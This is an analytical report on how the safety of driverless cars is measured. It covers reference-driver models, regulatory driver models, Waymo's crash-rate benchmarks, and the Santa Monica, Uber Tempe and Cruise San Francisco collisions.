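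The 100 per cent result is less surprising than it looks, because the drivers whom the software replaced had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without a sufficient gap. Software that obeys signals and keeps to its lane does not start such crashes. This would save lives, but it is little evidence of how the software behaves in an emergency. The responder cases are better evidence, though there are few of them. The software avoided all ten pedestrians who crossed or walked in its path, but software that hit a pedestrian in a quarter of such cases would still avoid all ten in about one of every 18 such tests.

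Waymo employed all the authors, wrote the software under test, chose which crashes to include and ran the simulator, so trusting the results also requires trusting the simulator. The set contains only crashes that human drivers had. If the software has a weakness no human shares, such as failing to brake for a person wearing reflective strips, ten years of human crashes will probably not expose it. Scanlon and colleagues warn against reading the results as a comprehensive estimate of safety.

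### A driver who never looks away

The original drivers in Chandler set a low standard, because the police reported that many of them were impaired. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a follow-up that Waymo issued in 2022, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the software with a better driver, a model that Waymo calls NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). Unlike any real person, this model is always sober and looking at the danger.

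The hardest part of building such a model is setting its response time. A fixed figure is simple, but people react faster when a danger develops quickly. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) adds that real traffic often has no clear moment from which to measure a response. NIEON therefore starts timing at the first sign of something surprising. For each type of conflict, analysts write down what a driver would expect at first (for instance, that the car ahead will keep its speed) and what is actually happening (it is braking hard). They mark when the first surprising evidence appears and when the evidence is complete. A statistical model fitted to recordings of human drivers converts the interval between the two marks into a response time. Analysts place the marks by hand under written guidelines, so the result still depends partly on their judgement.

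Once NIEON responds, its braking rises to 8.3 m/s² in just under 0.3 seconds. The simulation also runs braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and uses the best of the three outcomes as NIEON's result. A human driver would have to choose one maneuver without knowing how the others would turn out.

Only 16 of the responder cases in Chandler required an urgent manoeuvre from Waymo's software. The software prevented 12 of those collisions and NIEON prevented 10. Compared with the original crashes, the software cut the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent and NIEON cut it by 84 per cent, and NIEON did not do better in any case. A difference of two collisions is weak evidence, although the software left less than half as much injury risk as NIEON did.

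Leaving aside the three rear-end collisions, the software avoided 20 other crashes through ordinary driving, without any emergency manoeuvre. NIEON played no part in those cases because it takes as given everything the Waymo car did before the conflict, including its speed. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this and give a good reason for it: if both drivers arrive at the same speed and in the same position, any difference in the result comes from how they react. But the comparison therefore cannot show whether the car was going too fast to begin with.

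The study also provides little evidence of how a planner ranks manoeuvres. It scores a collision by the highest risk of serious injury to any one person, counts only the first impact, and assumes one occupant per vehicle. Endangering five people therefore scores the same as endangering one. If a car swerved away from a pedestrian, scraped a van and then hit a cyclist, the score would not include the risk to the cyclist.

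Waymo uses NIEON as a pass mark before it lets its cars drive without a human. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains that the software must do about as well as NIEON or better in each group of scenarios, each combining a type of conflict with a type of road user, so good results with cars cannot offset bad results with cyclists. Within a group, however, the software may do worse than NIEON in some scenarios if it makes up for it in others. The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur in traffic, so passing does not imply any particular crash rate. The tests also cover only conflicts that somebody else starts, and Waymo uses other methods to assess equipment failures such as a broken sensor.

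### The drivers in UN Regulation No. 157

Regulators use reference drivers too. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2021, was the first international regulation for approving an ADS and covers Level 3 systems on motorways. It includes two driver models for determining which collisions are preventable in three kinds of motorway conflict. The ADS must avoid the preventable collisions but only has to reduce the severity of the others, so if the model driver is less capable, the ADS has to avoid fewer collisions.

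Both models either do nothing or, once they identify a danger, brake as hard as they can. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, criticised this in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022). Good drivers also drive defensively, slowing down gently when they see trouble developing so that no emergency arises. The researchers made the same criticism of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's set of formal distance rules.

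Whether a collision counts as preventable can depend on which model driver is used for comparison. In a hypothetical case, a car travelling at 108 km/h is about to overtake a van doing 72 km/h when the van pulls out 15 metres ahead. A model driver who responds after one second and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 17 metres to slow to the van's speed, so the collision counts as unpreventable. A second driver notices the van drifting towards the line two seconds before it pulls out and eases off at 2 m/s². When the van pulls out, she is 19 metres behind it and closing more slowly. Even if she also takes a second to respond, she needs only about 9 metres to slow to the van's speed. Judged against her, the collision was preventable and the ADS should have avoided it.

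The Joint Research Centre's alternative, the Fuzzy Safety Model, behaves more like the second driver. In fuzzy logic, a statement such as "that van is too close" can be partly true, so the model can brake a little when the danger is slight. The researchers found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable cases. Their model's classifications also matched real traffic data best of the four models they compared, and a proposal to amend the regulation adopted it. However, the researchers were evaluating their own model, and they used motorway traffic, which does not include children stepping out between stopped cars.

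A yes-or-no classification also does not show how close a case is. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses simulation to estimate the probability that a skilled, attentive driver would fail to avoid a collision. It does not settle whether its model of that driver is the right one. The same doubt applies to any rule that requires an ADS to match a "competent and careful" human.

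### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo Jaguar dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The empty car then turned left into 24th Street and drove north. The morning was clear and dry. In the oncoming lane, five vehicles were queuing at the intersection the Jaguar had just left, where both they and the Jaguar had a stop sign. NHTSA (2026) noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

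According to preliminary findings that the NTSB released in March, a nine-year-old got out of the last vehicle in the queue through its right rear door, on the side away from the Jaguar. She went towards the front of the vehicle and quickly crossed the road through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a tall SUV that stood between her and the approaching Jaguar.

The Jaguar was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, struck the pedestrian near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She had come from the car's left, so she had already crossed most of its width. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its preliminary findings give no impact speed, and the figure of under 6 mph comes from Waymo.

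Waymo also said its "peer-reviewed model" showed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, and that the difference demonstrated the car's safety benefit. The injury curve fitted to Tefft's figures gives an average risk of severe injury of about 8 per cent at 14 mph and 2 to 3 per cent at 6 mph, although both speeds are below the range of his data points.

### When the comparison starts

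Waymo did not name the model in its statement, but the description fits NIEON. If so, the comparison began when the child appeared, and the modeled human was driving at 17 mph, the same speed as the Waymo car. In that case, the whole difference between 14 mph and 6 mph comes from the car reacting sooner. If both brake as NIEON does, the car must have started braking about a quarter of a second before the human. That advantage is plausible for software that monitors the road continuously, and nothing in the NTSB's findings contradicts it.

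A rough calculation shows how much depends on the inherited speed. Waymo did not give the human's response time, so suppose it was 0.75 seconds. To hit the child at 14 mph, the human must then have been nearly 8 metres from the point of impact when she came into view. Keeping that distance, the response time and the braking the same, and changing only the speed of approach, gives these results:

| Human driver's speed when the child appears | Speed at impact |
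|---|---|
| 25 mph (the limit at that spot) | 25 mph |
| 17 mph (the Waymo car's speed) | 14 mph |
| 15 mph (the limit 40 feet earlier) | 8 mph |
| 13 mph | stops in time |

The figure of 8 mph becomes 9 with a response time of half a second and 7 with a full second, and the driver at 13 mph still stops in both cases. A human with slower reactions than the software could therefore have avoided the child by driving 4 mph slower. A human driving at the legal limit would have hit her before the brakes slowed the car much. Waymo's figure may be correct for a driver who approached exactly as its car did, but approaching a few miles per hour faster or slower can matter as much as the car's faster reaction did.

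Which approach to expect of a careful driver is a matter of judgement. In Waymo's favour, its car was 8 mph below the limit, and plenty of people would have driven faster. But the school, the time of day and the queue of cars were all apparent before the child stepped out, and the 15 mph zone ended only 1.6 seconds' drive behind the car at 17 mph. Safety experts quoted in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) made the general point that context, judgement and experience help to avoid crashes, as well as quick reactions. The NTSB's findings do not show whether the car was holding 17 mph as a precaution or was still speeding up after its turn.

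### A reference driver that anticipates

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, a newer reference driver developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo says ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and stays out of a conflict. The Santa Monica comparison lacked this.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying model. Many times a second, the model predicts several possible movements of the other vehicle and calculates how badly its current plan would turn out. It adds up these predicted bad outcomes as a measure of surprise. When the total crosses a threshold, it makes a new plan, which may involve braking, steering or both. It evaluates only a limited number of plans, as people do under time pressure.

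The researchers compared the model with human data in three situations: a car ahead brakes suddenly, an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane, and a car turns out of a side road without giving way. In one version of the oncoming-car situation, the car heads straight for the driver. Most people tested in a driving simulator crashed in this version, and the model crashed in 82 per cent of runs. When the researchers let the model evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52 per cent.

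The 82 per cent crash rate describes human drivers well, but it is a lenient pass mark, since an ADS that crashed in 80 runs out of 100 would beat it. Anyone who uses such a model in approval has to decide whether to base the standard on how well attentive people drive or how well they ought to drive.

None of the three situations involves a pedestrian, and in each the danger comes from another vehicle, so they are weak evidence about how a careful driver would pass a school. The model builds on earlier work about how drivers cope with hidden areas, so extending it to streets near schools is plausible. But the modelled driver expects others to follow the rules until they visibly break them. A driver who expected every child at drop-off time to wait at the kerb would have no reason to slow down, so the extended model would have to include a different expectation for these streets.

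Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers could adapt it to simulate the drive along 24th Street from the turn onwards. They would need the car's speed throughout that drive, but Waymo and the NTSB have published only its speed before braking, 17 mph.

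## Crash records of driverless fleets

Once driverless cars are in regular service, researchers can count all their crashes and compare the rate with that of people driving in the same places, instead of judging one conflict at a time against a reference driver. Waymo publishes the largest such record. On its Safety Impact Data Hub, it reports 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

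| Crashes with | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in the Waymo car | about 286 | 13 | −95% |

Waymo gives percentages, rates and differences, and the totals above follow from them by arithmetic.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

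The human rates come from state records of police-reported crashes, divided by estimates of the miles people drove. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet's crashes per mile are comparable to the second rate. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a fleet with the lower number makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is relative to human drivers.

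NHTSA estimates that drivers do not report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo multiplies the recorded human rate for these crashes by 1.47 (1 ÷ 0.68). Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary from place to place. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious-injury crashes or airbag deployments, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

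Waymo also adjusts for location, because its taxis spend more time in busy districts than the average driver does. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. The benchmark for a taxi fleet that does 70 per cent of its driving downtown should be 4.8. Waymo divides each city into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its taxis drive there. It cannot adjust for time of day in this way, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

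The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news report, says Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites. None of the five areas gets much snow.

Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data do not list vehicles that were not touched. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves out some evidence about how a car weighs harm. If a Waymo car swerved to avoid a child and, without touching a cyclist, forced her into a parked van, the cyclist's injury would not count. Dangerous driving in which nobody is hit, such as illegally passing a stopped school bus, does not count either.

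### Journal studies, insurers and an outside check

Waymo researchers developed the method for comparing the company's crash rates with those of human drivers and published it in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and sorted crashes into 11 types. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96 per cent below the human benchmark, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent. No type of crash was significantly more common than with human drivers.

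Insurance claims data avoid the problem of crashes that are not reported to the police. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have done two studies of liability claims, which other people bring against the owner of a vehicle. In the first, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) found 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no bodily injury claims. The second covered 25 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims. Waymo describes the second study as still under peer review. Three of the six people who wrote the first study also co-wrote Waymo's 2024 study of its crash rate, so Swiss Re contributed a different kind of data but not a separate research team.

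A more independent check came from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the reports that companies filed with the federal government on 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They picked out the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, disregarding damage to expensive sensors. Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo car, in about 50 million miles of driving. This rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68 per cent below the human rate of 4.06. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The study still relied on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies for the crash descriptions.

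Waymo puts the human rate in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Teoh and colleagues counted the whole urban area, including Oakland, did not weight it by where Waymo drives, and added nothing for unreported crashes. They also left out Waymo's minor crashes. Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco is 76 per cent below the human rate on their figures and 90 per cent below it on Waymo's. Waymo's cars do much better than human drivers on both, but the exact percentage depends heavily on the benchmark.

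### Who is harmed

Waymo's breakdown by type of crash gives some idea of who benefits. These are the main types of crash with a reported injury:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
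| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

A minimum standard for distributing risk is that no group should be worse off than with human drivers. On these figures, Waymo's fleet meets that standard for all three groups of vulnerable road users. Together they had 24 injury crashes with Waymo cars, 88 per cent fewer than the 201 expected. If the software protected its passengers at the expense of pedestrians or cyclists, the reduction for those groups would probably be much smaller.

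The result for cyclists is less secure than that for pedestrians. In the urban areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers had about 0.05 police-reported crashes with cyclists per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have only 14 such crashes in 271.3 million miles instead of 65, and Waymo's 9 could be lower by chance. For pedestrians, the same calculation gives 23 expected crashes against Waymo's 7, which is still a clear reduction. The lower benchmark for cyclists is probably too strict, since cyclists are more common in the dense districts where Waymo operates. But most of the claimed benefit to cyclists depends on the adjustments for location and unreported crashes. In their smaller sample of driverless crashes, Teoh and colleagues found 3 with cyclists and 1 with a pedestrian, and neither rate differed significantly from the human one.

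Front-to-rear collisions account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40 per cent less often, though that difference could be due to chance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, examined the more serious rear-end crashes involving driverless cars from all companies. The automated car hit the other vehicle about once for every eight times it was hit, whereas the two are equally common among human drivers.

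A car that brakes hard for a pedestrian shifts some of the risk to whoever is following. The smaller reduction in front-to-rear crashes is equally consistent with a planner that often shifts risk this way and with inattentive drivers hitting automated cars that brake no harder than people do. Jang found that automated cars were stationary in these crashes no more often than human-driven ones, but this is only an indirect check for unusual braking.

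The airbag figures also show an uneven benefit. Crashes in which the Waymo car's own airbags deployed were 95 per cent below the benchmark. Crashes in which only another vehicle's airbags deployed, calculated by subtracting the first group from all airbag crashes, were lower by roughly half. This does not necessarily mean that the software favours its own passengers, because a driver who runs into the back of a stationary Waymo car has a frontal impact, which usually triggers the airbags. Federal reports give only the worst injury in each crash, without saying who suffered it, so nobody can divide the injuries between the two vehicles.

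### Three serious crashes

Waymo's percentages for individual cities imply that two of its three crashes with serious injury or death happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Because the count is so small, the 95 per cent interval is wide, running from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85 and 99 per cent. The count could also rise, because Waymo includes a crash only once a police report confirms the injury and classes it as "unknown" while that report is missing.

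Even at the lower end, a reduction of 85 per cent is large. But three crashes provide almost no evidence of how the planner chooses between people. Even if all three had been dilemma crashes and the planner had chosen correctly each time, an assessor could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it chooses wrongly in fewer than 63 per cent of dilemmas. A planner that chose by coin toss would get all three right one time in eight.

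It is also unlikely that all three were dilemmas. In 28 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the car was standing still. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes the only death in the reports the newspaper examined, which ran from June 2025 to May 2026. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by a passenger car. The Waymo car's planning software could hardly have chosen who was hurt.

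Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. This agrees with Kalra and Paddock's estimate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 435 million miles.

Crash records are also a biased sample of the planner's choices. If a car faces a dilemma, takes the less dangerous path and hits nobody, no crash report follows. The record contains only the cases that ended badly, including some in which the planner picked the better option. A fleet can also have an excellent record while its planner chooses badly. Suppose human drivers get into 100 dilemma crashes over some distance, and a driverless fleet gets into only 5 because it slows down early. The fleet would have a far better record even if its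 planner picked the worse option in all 5. Waymo's low crash rates are good evidence that its cars keep out of most dangerous situations, which protects more people than a perfect ranking of manoeuvres would, but they are not evidence of how well the planner ranks manoeuvres.

### Other companies

No other American company has a comparable public record. NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes since 2021, but not mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted the crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, and found 41 for Cruise's driverless cars, 64 for Waymo's, and 10 for Zoox's cars, whether supervised or not. These counts don't show whether Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had a higher crash rate than Waymo.

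An earlier comparison suggests that crash rates can differ a great deal between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that driverless Cruise cars in San Francisco had a higher crash rate than Waymo's, using mileage that both companies had filed with a state regulator. The figures are rough because the sample covered only about a million miles for Waymo and fewer for Cruise, but they are a good reason not to apply Waymo's results to other companies.

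Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. At first an employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car, so the early crash record reflects that person's attention as well as the software. Tesla withheld the descriptions of its early crashes from the public as confidential business information, so the public federal data showed that a collision had happened, but not how the car and the other party had been moving or what else the car could have done.

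Redactions are a wider problem. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the descriptions they read were partly redacted, and that companies had withheld some descriptions completely. The visible parts are not always complete either. Jang used a language model to estimate from the descriptions which crashes people would have reported to the police. In at least 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag had deployed, the company's description did not mention it. The wording can also mislead readers about who hit whom. Contact data showed the automated car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified it that way in only 7 based on the companies' accounts.

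The reporting categories also make the crash data harder to interpret. For a car without a driver, Waymo enters "none" as the type of operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search of the 2021 to 2024 data for "none" returns 455 Waymo crashes and one other. The federal form does not distinguish a remote employee who steers the car from one who only gives it advice.

Raw counts from these reports are just as easy to misread. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) mentions 797 Waymo crashes in six months. The order long counted any physical contact as a crash, and in 41 per cent of the collisions Waymo analysed, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. NHTSA raised the threshold for property damage in June 2025, which makes later reports easier to compare with police data but harder to compare with earlier reports.

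### Average drivers and empty cars

Critics argue that the average driver is too easy a standard. The human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and old cars without automatic emergency braking. According to Infobae, some critics think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic braking.

The age of human-driven cars does not seem to explain most of Waymo's advantage. The second Swiss Re study also compared Waymo's taxis with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and the taxis' property damage claims were still 86 per cent lower and their bodily injury claims 90 per cent lower. Automatic braking mainly prevents a driver from running into the vehicle ahead, so it cannot easily explain a 96 per cent reduction at intersections.

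The point about drunk and distracted drivers is harder to answer. Waymo argues that the average shows what happens when its cars replace the driving people actually do, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Both claims are reasonable. Teoh and colleagues also defend the average as a useful baseline, but warn that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". These crash rates cannot establish that a car matches a competent and careful driver, which is the standard in the new UN rules.

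Empty cars also complicate the injury comparison. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang found an injury in 28 per cent of the more serious driverless crashes and 66 per cent of comparable human ones. Among occupied driverless cars, the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The reduction in airbag crashes is similar to the reduction in injuries, which supports this reply. Empty cars therefore probably exaggerate the reduction in injuries somewhat but do not account for most of it.

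Infobae also reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that aggregated dashboards can act as publicity that plays down unusual cases. He is surely right about dilemma crashes, because an average hides the individual cases an assessor wants to see. Waymo partly meets the objection by publishing the federal report numbers behind each total, which lets outsiders look up individual crashes. They would still need the sensor recordings to find out which manoeuvres were available to the car.

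### Many versions in one total

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles combines miles driven by every version of the software and several kinds of vehicle. If a new version were three times as likely as the others to injure someone, and had driven 5 per cent of the miles, the combined injury rate would rise by a tenth. The published reduction would fall from 82 to 80 per cent, a change that could easily go unnoticed.

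Waymo replies that splitting the data would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions, and that most of the miles are recent anyway. About four-fifths were driven after January 2025. It adds that researchers routinely pool data from different manufacturers' systems when they study a technology such as automatic braking. Pooling is a sensible way to find out whether driverless taxis have reduced injuries so far, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to release the next version. Waymo treats that as a separate question, which it answers through its safety case.

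Crash data from a shorter period cover fewer software versions, although a company may still release several in three months. Waymo (2026) had reported 220 million miles through March, and *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives a total of 45 fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark. These figures imply about three serious crashes, the same number as for the first 170 million miles, so the next 50 million apparently added none. Human drivers would have had about 10 over that distance. Those three months alone show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of serious crashes was at most 30 per cent of the human one, which is a weaker result than the combined one but still useful.

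### From one release to the next

All of this evidence comes from cars already carrying passengers, among people who never agreed to take part in a test. In 2021, when Waymo's driverless service was new, its cars drove only about 330,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix. The crash record can show afterwards that releasing the cars was a good decision, which gives some confidence in the process behind it. Waymo uses the record this way, to check its safety case after deployment.

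How much confidence carries over to a new version depends on how similar it is to the old one and how thoroughly engineers have tested the changes. Zhao and colleagues showed that even a 1 per cent doubt that the new version is as good as the old can require millions more miles. A long run of good releases would be encouraging, but Waymo's combined totals do not show how each release performed. The record also provides little evidence about places and conditions that the fleet has not yet encountered. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that current federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their mileage by month, location and type of supervision.

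With such data, a regulator could catch some bad updates soon after release. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week and has about 11 injury crashes every four weeks. If an update doubled that rate, the fleet would have about 21 in the first four weeks, and a simple statistical test would have about an 85 per cent chance of detecting the change. By then the update would have caused about 11 additional injury crashes. This is a strong argument for trying a new version on a few cars first, even though that slows detection. Detecting a doubling of serious crashes with the same reliability would take nearly a billion miles, or more than four and a half years at the fleet's current weekly mileage.

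## Investigations of single failures

Crash rates measure only how often a fleet hurts people, but investigators can sometimes work out from a single car's log how the software misjudged a situation. In the United States, two federal agencies do most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, without assigning blame. NHTSA looks for defects and can demand a recall, which for a driverless car usually means a software update.

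### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline from the car's log:

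| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
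| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Recognises an emergency, holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alarm, plans to slow gently |

The sensors first detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, several times the distance the car needed to stop. But whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions and could no longer tell how it was moving. It then predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would eventually continue along its lane. It also did not predict that anyone would cross outside a crosswalk. It might have predicted Herzberg's crossing from her movement if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, but it never gave her that label.

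The software detected the woman as an obstacle but not as a person. For more than four seconds it predicted no collision, so the expected harm to her, based on that prediction, was effectively zero.

A written rule then governed the last 1.2 seconds. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard, and it did not alert the supervising driver. It then braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false detections of hazards would make its cars brake violently.

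The last part of the rule ranks manoeuvres poorly because it ignores reductions in impact speed. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software detected the emergency. If it had started braking immediately within Uber's limits, a simple calculation puts the impact speed at 30 to 35 mph, because the brakes would have taken more than a second to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². If deceleration had built up at 20 m/s³, the faster rate Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. On the injury curve fitted to Tefft's figures, that lowers the average risk of severe injury from about 76 per cent to 21 per cent.

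Uber relied on the supervising driver to prevent such a crash. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The NTSB also noted that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and even worse when failures are rare. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

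Uber could have discovered these faults before the crash. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber also trained the operators with motorised dummies on a closed course. After the crash, the British organisation Thatcham Research sent a dummy with a bicycle across the path of a standard Volvo of the same model, which avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. The same test with Uber's software would probably have revealed the changing labels. A reviewer reading the specification could have found the rule against braking to soften a crash.

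Uber's crash record gave much less warning. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents with cars in autonomous mode, none of which was a collision with a pedestrian. In 33 of them, another vehicle had struck the test car.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

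After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, to allow for people crossing the road anywhere, and to brake immediately even if a collision is unavoidable. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second employee back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and stopped in time. This is weak evidence that the software was fixed more generally, because the engineers already knew which crash it had to avoid. Uber also reported that removing the delay before braking had not caused more false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

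### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise called its robotaxi's first impact with a pedestrian unavoidable, but the car's software then chose to pull over, dragging her 20 feet. Pulling over to clear the lane is appropriate after some collisions, and the software did so here because it had classified a head-on impact as a side collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes the three errors that the engineering firm Exponent identified. The software failed to detect where the woman was,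 misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

The software first failed to register where the person was, which made its estimate of harm wrong. Ranking pulling over above staying put also looks wrong. According to Cruise, the software had detected that the car had hit a pedestrian, so it should have allowed for the possibility that she was underneath. Suppose there is only a 1 in 100 chance of this, and moving the car would then injure her seriously half the time. The expected harm of pulling over is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 serious injuries, or one for every 200 such manoeuvres, which is too high a risk to take to avoid blocking a lane for a few minutes.

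A developer could have tested whether the car would drag a person after an impact, either with a dummy lying against the front of the car or with a simulation that continues past the impact. Many tests stop too early to detect this. Waymo's reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, for example, counted only the first impact. A planner could do very well in such a test and still drag someone afterwards.

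The investigation also showed that regulators had received incomplete evidence. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that Cruise said it had tried to show regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging, but that they received only part of it because of connection problems. General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for three months. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the firm concluded that Cruise's leaders had not intentionally misled regulators, but had left out vital information because of technical difficulties, bad decisions and misplaced priorities.

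In November 2024 the US Justice Department announced that Cruise had admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and had agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A regulator who relied on the company's first account would have known about the collision that another driver caused, but not about the part for which Cruise's software was responsible.

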